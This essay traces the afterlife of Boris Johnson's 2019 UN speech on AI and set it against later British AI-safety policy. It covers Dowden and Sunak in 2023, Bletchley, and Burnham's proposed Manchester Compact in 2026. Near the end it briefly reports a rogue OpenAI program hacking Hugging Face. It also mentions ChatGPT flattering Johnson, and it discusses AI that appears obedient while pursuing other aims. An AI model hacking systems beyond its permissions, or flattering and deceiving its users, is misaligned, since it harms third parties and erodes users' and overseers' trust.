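OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within a year British ministers were quoting a warning of human extinction in major speeches. Johnson had asked about robots that might "cull the human race" four years earlier, but hardly anyone seems to have gone back to his speech to argue that it was or wasn't prescient. The one clear exception is a 2025 history of British AI policy.

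### How people remembered the speech

Before ChatGPT, people remembered the speech mainly as a comic clip. The Independent ran a ninety-second video, *Boris Johnson’s bizarre speech on ‘limbless chickens’ at UN in 2019*, as Johnson prepared to address the General Assembly in New York again, probably in September 2021. The newspaper led with the chickens, called the jokes "cringeworthy" and noted the bemused look of Britain's UN ambassador.

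In July 2023 a different part of the speech went viral. Facebook users shared Johnson's lines about sensors and round-the-clock surveillance with the words "He just told us the Smart City Agenda", referring to a conspiracy theory that a powerful few use smart cities to enslave everyone else. Vivek J (2023) rated the claim false in *Old speech of Boris Johnson taken out of context*, written for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, because Johnson was warning about surveillance rather than announcing it.

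That verdict is right, but the fact-check has an error of its own. Vivek J presented a sentence from UN News, "Like nuclear power, it is capable of both great good and harm", as Johnson's words. In the original report, "it" was the internet. Vivek J left out the sentence that made this clear, so the comparison appears to be about AI, and Johnson seems to have said more about AI than he did.

In October 2023, Rishi Sunak gave a speech on AI as prime minister. In *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, the political journalist Heale (2023) thought "Dr Doom" a fitting nickname for Sunak and called his speech "a world away from the brillo and boosterism offered by Boris Johnson". Heale didn't mention Johnson's UN speech. "Boosterism" fits the half of that speech in which Johnson rejected "anti-scientific pessimism", but not the half in which he frightened people.

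Sceptics about AI risk had an even better reason to bring the speech up. Orlowski (2023), in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, mocked Westminster for believing in "Terminator AI". Johnson's talk of terminators at the UN would have suited this argument well, but Orlowski didn't mention it, and the earliest government document he used was a strategy from 2021. His omission proves little on its own, but together with Heale's it suggests that people arguing about AI in 2023 had mostly forgotten the speech.

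Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman discussed the speech in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They wrote that Johnson used the speech "to bring the focus on AI regulation back to the most extreme risks", and quoted his lines about helpful robots and terminators. They added that this "did not immediately translate into policy action".

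This is generous to Johnson. He did mention an extreme risk when Parliament was mostly discussing other things. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had considered superintelligent machines and decided that AI's real risks were "far more mundane". But Johnson only asked one question about AI, offered two answers, and didn't propose regulating it, which is very little to change the focus of a policy debate.

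### Who or what does the harm

Three texts from 2023 show what the later concern was. In a one-sentence statement, more than 350 scientists and industry leaders called on the world to treat the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) printed the statement in full that May. Britain's UN address in September, *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly* (Dowden, 2023), was mostly about AI and quoted the statement, as did *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) on 26 October.

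Dowden divided the main risks of the most advanced AI into "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". He didn't define these terms, but misuse normally means that people deliberately use AI to do harm, misadventure means accidents, and misalignment means that the system itself pursues something people did not want. Johnson's lines read quite differently depending on whether a company, a state or the AI system does the harm.

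Johnson's remarks about control are mostly about companies such as Google and the personal data they hold, whereas Dowden was talking about "losing control of the machines themselves".

The Alexa line sounds the most modern, but it describes surveillance rather than misalignment. Johnson said that a future Alexa "will pretend to take orders", which out of context resembles AI researchers' worry about systems that appear obedient while pursuing something else. In the speech, the device then watches its owner, "Clucking her tongue and stamping her foot", and stores a record of the owner's habits. The clucking is a joke about a disapproving servant. The device deceives its owner but does what its makers want, and the harm would come from whoever holds the recordings, most likely a company, or a state that can get at the company's data.

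Johnson's question about machines "insidiously programmed to fool us" is also about people, namely the programmers and whoever employs them, so it belongs under misuse. Dowden's closest example is criminals who dupe voters with deepfakes and bots.

The largest difference between 2019 and 2023 is over whether designers know what their machines will do. Someone who programs a machine to cheat does know, but Dowden passed on the argument that the creators of advanced AI "don't even know how it works" and cannot predict its behaviour. Johnson wanted everyone to be able to see the ethical judgements in a design, which helps if a designer is hiding a judgement but much less if the designer doesn't know what the system has learned. Dowden and Sunak therefore wanted governments to test the systems.

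Johnson's warnings about constant surveillance and real-time censorship mainly concern states. Ministers still mentioned this danger in 2023, but Dowden gave it only five words, "even states suppressing their peoples", at the end of a list of existing harms. Johnson had spent far longer on surveillance than on extinction, but by 2023 the government was emphasising extinction more.

The line about terminators is the only one of these in which the AI system might plausibly be the source of the harm. Johnson said they would be "sent back from the future" but didn't say who had sent them. In the film, an AI system does. Like the May 2023 statement, the line is about the end of humanity, and nothing else in the speech comes as close to that statement.

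Sunak's version included much of what Johnson had left out: what kind of system he meant, roughly how likely he thought the danger was and how far experts disagreed. He said that humanity "could lose control of AI completely" through superintelligence, and described this as the most unlikely but most extreme case. He told people not to lose sleep over it and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen. Like Johnson, he didn't explain how people would lose control.

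### An early warning or a passing joke

Johnson's terminators can't be dismissed just because he didn't explain them. The May 2023 statement has no explanation either, and Hayward suspected that a single sentence was the only way to get everyone to sign. But that statement got its authority from its signatories. Johnson told a joke and moved on to chickens without giving an argument or citing any experts, although experts were available. As Ritchie and colleagues recount, Stephen Hawking had warned in 2014 that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the danger the same year. Dowden, by contrast, answered the charge of science fiction by pointing to what experts had said.

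Those dates also limit how far Johnson can be called early. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had already raised AI in his first address to the General Assembly, before Johnson became prime minister (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*).

At the time, Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk anticipated the misuse half of the 2023 agenda much better than Johnson did. He had advised Johnson to forget about the Terminator and worry about terrorists, criminals and deepfakes, all of which appear in Dowden's or Sunak's speech.

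The speech reads more like the 2023 position on who should make decisions about technology and when safeguards should be introduced. Johnson complained that company boardrooms and standards groups were "writing the rulebooks of the future", and in 2023 Dowden and Sunak both said that technology companies should not mark their own homework. Johnson wanted safeguards and values built in "from the outset", because the internet had caught governments unawares. Dowden similarly criticised "retrospective regulation" and wanted guardrails to develop alongside the technology. Johnson, however, was talking about emerging technology in general.

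His government then did little about extreme risks from AI. Its National AI Strategy of September 2021 dealt with existential risk in three paragraphs on the last of 62 pages, which Orlowski thought sensible. Ritchie and colleagues note that the closing section did propose future work on the subject. In July 2022, while Johnson was still in office, the government asked regulators in a policy paper to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". That his ministers did so little in almost three years suggests Johnson may not have intended the terminators as a serious warning.

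Other governments, including Sunak's, were also slow. Hayward described British policy in the spring of 2023 as still "keenly light touch", with no new regulator and little appetite for new law. Even in October, Heale quoted James Phillips, a former government adviser, who saw "no consensus among governments about whether AI is a big risk". Johnson's failure to follow up is therefore weak evidence that he was insincere, though it is better evidence that the speech had no influence on what came later. Ritchie and colleagues credit ChatGPT with galvanising the government's concern, and they don't suggest that anyone in 2023 was acting on Johnson's warning.

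I think the speech anticipated some of the government's response in 2023 and very little of the danger that prompted it.

### What became of the London summit

The summit was Johnson's most concrete proposal, and so the easiest part of the speech to follow up. He planned to hold it in 2020, but there is no sign that it met that year. The Covid-19 pandemic is the obvious explanation, but the government doesn't appear to have given one publicly.

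The Future Tech Forum, a technology summit, met at London's Science Museum on 29 and 30 November 2021. In her opening keynote, *Future Tech Forum*, the digital secretary, Nadine Dorries, said that Johnson had "announced this summit" in his 2019 UN speech. She also borrowed his phrase "the broadest possible coalition".

The *Future Tech Forum Chair's Report*, from Dorries's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, instead described the forum as a commitment under Britain's 2021 presidency of the G7, a group of large rich democracies. Both accounts could be true, since the G7 presidency would have been a convenient way to keep an older promise. But Dorries had an obvious reason to credit the prime minister she worked for, and the connection to the UN speech depends on her statement.

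The coalition was also narrower than the phrase suggests. According to the government's closing statement, also called *Future Tech Forum* (2021), representatives came from "over 20 like-minded democratic countries", alongside people from industry and elsewhere. This at least fits one part of Johnson's speech, where he gave the mission to Britain "and all who share our values".

The agenda was much closer to Johnson's speech than to the 2023 summit. Participants discussed the internet's technical standards, trust in how companies and governments use data, and the threat from authoritarian states. They spent several sessions on health and climate. AI came up mainly as a tool for detecting cancer earlier, forecasting electricity demand or deciding when to charge electric cars. DCMS also recorded some discussion of keeping AI "human-centred" and of the ethical questions it raises, but losing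 control of AI was not among the main themes.

Dorries came closer to the subject than the agenda did when she told the forum that almost all experts expected machines to be more intelligent than humans within this century. This was a more direct statement about advanced AI than anything Johnson said at the UN. Two years later Sunak treated the same prospect as a possible route to catastrophe, but Dorries used it only to show how quickly technology was moving, then talked about misinformation, repression and competition.

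The government initially left open the possibility of more forums like this one. By 2022, when DCMS published its report, the government was calling the forum "a one-off event" and planning to continue the discussion with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 seems to have been a separate project. Sunak wanted countries to agree on the nature of AI's risks and work with companies to test systems before release. His guest list was very different from the forum's. He invited China, on the grounds that a serious strategy had to try to include all the leading AI powers.

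No source appears to trace Bletchley to Johnson. Ritchie and colleagues instead connect it to the 2018 Lords committee, which had suggested a global summit on the ethics of AI in London by the end of 2019. They say this idea "eventually came to pass" at Bletchley, but give no evidence that Sunak's advisers took it from the committee. If they are right about the precedent, Johnson's summit was not original either, since the Lords had proposed something similar, with a clearer focus on AI, more than a year before he spoke.

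Dowden mentioned neither Johnson's invitation nor the 2021 forum when he promoted another British technology summit at the General Assembly in 2023. This is probably the most telling evidence, because he had been Johnson's technology secretary until shortly before the forum. He may have had political reasons to avoid Johnson's name, but he also accurately called Bletchley "Our first ever AI Safety Summit".

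### From ChatGPT to the Manchester Compact

Johnson has become an enthusiastic user of AI. In October 2025 he told the broadcaster Al Arabiya English that he used ChatGPT while writing books and got replies calling his questions clever. The broadcaster posted a clip of the interview on 15 October, which The London Economic reproduced. The Independent's *Boris Johnson gushes over using ChatGPT while writing books* quotes him as saying "I love ChatGPT." He also wanted the government to use AI to cut the cost of legal and planning work on projects such as HS2, a high-speed railway.

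In his 2019 speech, Johnson asked how people could know that machines were not programmed to fool them. In a 2025 interview, he recommended an AI system partly because it flattered him, though he may have been joking about the flattery. Neither article about the interview quotes him on the risks of AI, but both covered only parts of it.

The interview fits the hopeful half of the UN speech fairly well. Johnson had imagined "Helpful robots washing and caring for an ageing population", and in 2025 he described an automated system that would remind a "Mrs Miggins" to take her pill and offer her help with the shopping. Olivia Barber, who reported this for the left-wing site Left Foot Forward, noted that he wanted to cut the cost of care. The remarks she quoted don't include his worry about a "cold and heartless future" of automated decisions.

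Secretary-General António Guterres raised the subject of killer robots again at the General Assembly in September 2026. He told leaders that "Killer robots must have no place in our future" and that machines must never make life-and-death decisions. A new UN scientific report supported his concern, warning of a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm. Less than an hour later, Donald Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and mocked people who said "that robots are going to attack us".

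Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that neither speech was useful. He thought Guterres had made the issue into "a science-fiction movie" and Trump had made it "a nonissue". Johnson had arguably done both in 2019, when he mentioned the terminators and, within a couple of minutes, called fear of technology a deep human instinct that he rejected. Hoffmann thought the interesting debate was about which mechanisms would keep powerful autonomous systems under control. Johnson had not discussed that question.

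By then the danger was also less hypothetical. A rogue OpenAI program had hacked the company Hugging Face, whose head was due to speak to the Security Council along with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies.

At the same gathering, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told business leaders that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI. Johnson had asked for "a common set of global principles" to guide the standards for new technology. The wording is strikingly similar, but it is ordinary diplomatic language, and there is no evidence that Burnham was thinking of Johnson's speech.

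Burnham went much further on 30 November, saying in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He was worried about AI that could improve itself without human direction, in ways people might not understand or be able to control. Researchers call this loss of control, and the danger comes from the system even if no company or state intends harm.

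Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He wants AI to do what people want, and people to be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. He also wants developers to report incidents quickly, and independent experts to check how developers manage the risks. These last two requests go further than the transparency Johnson asked for, because they cover behaviour that a system's designers did not expect.
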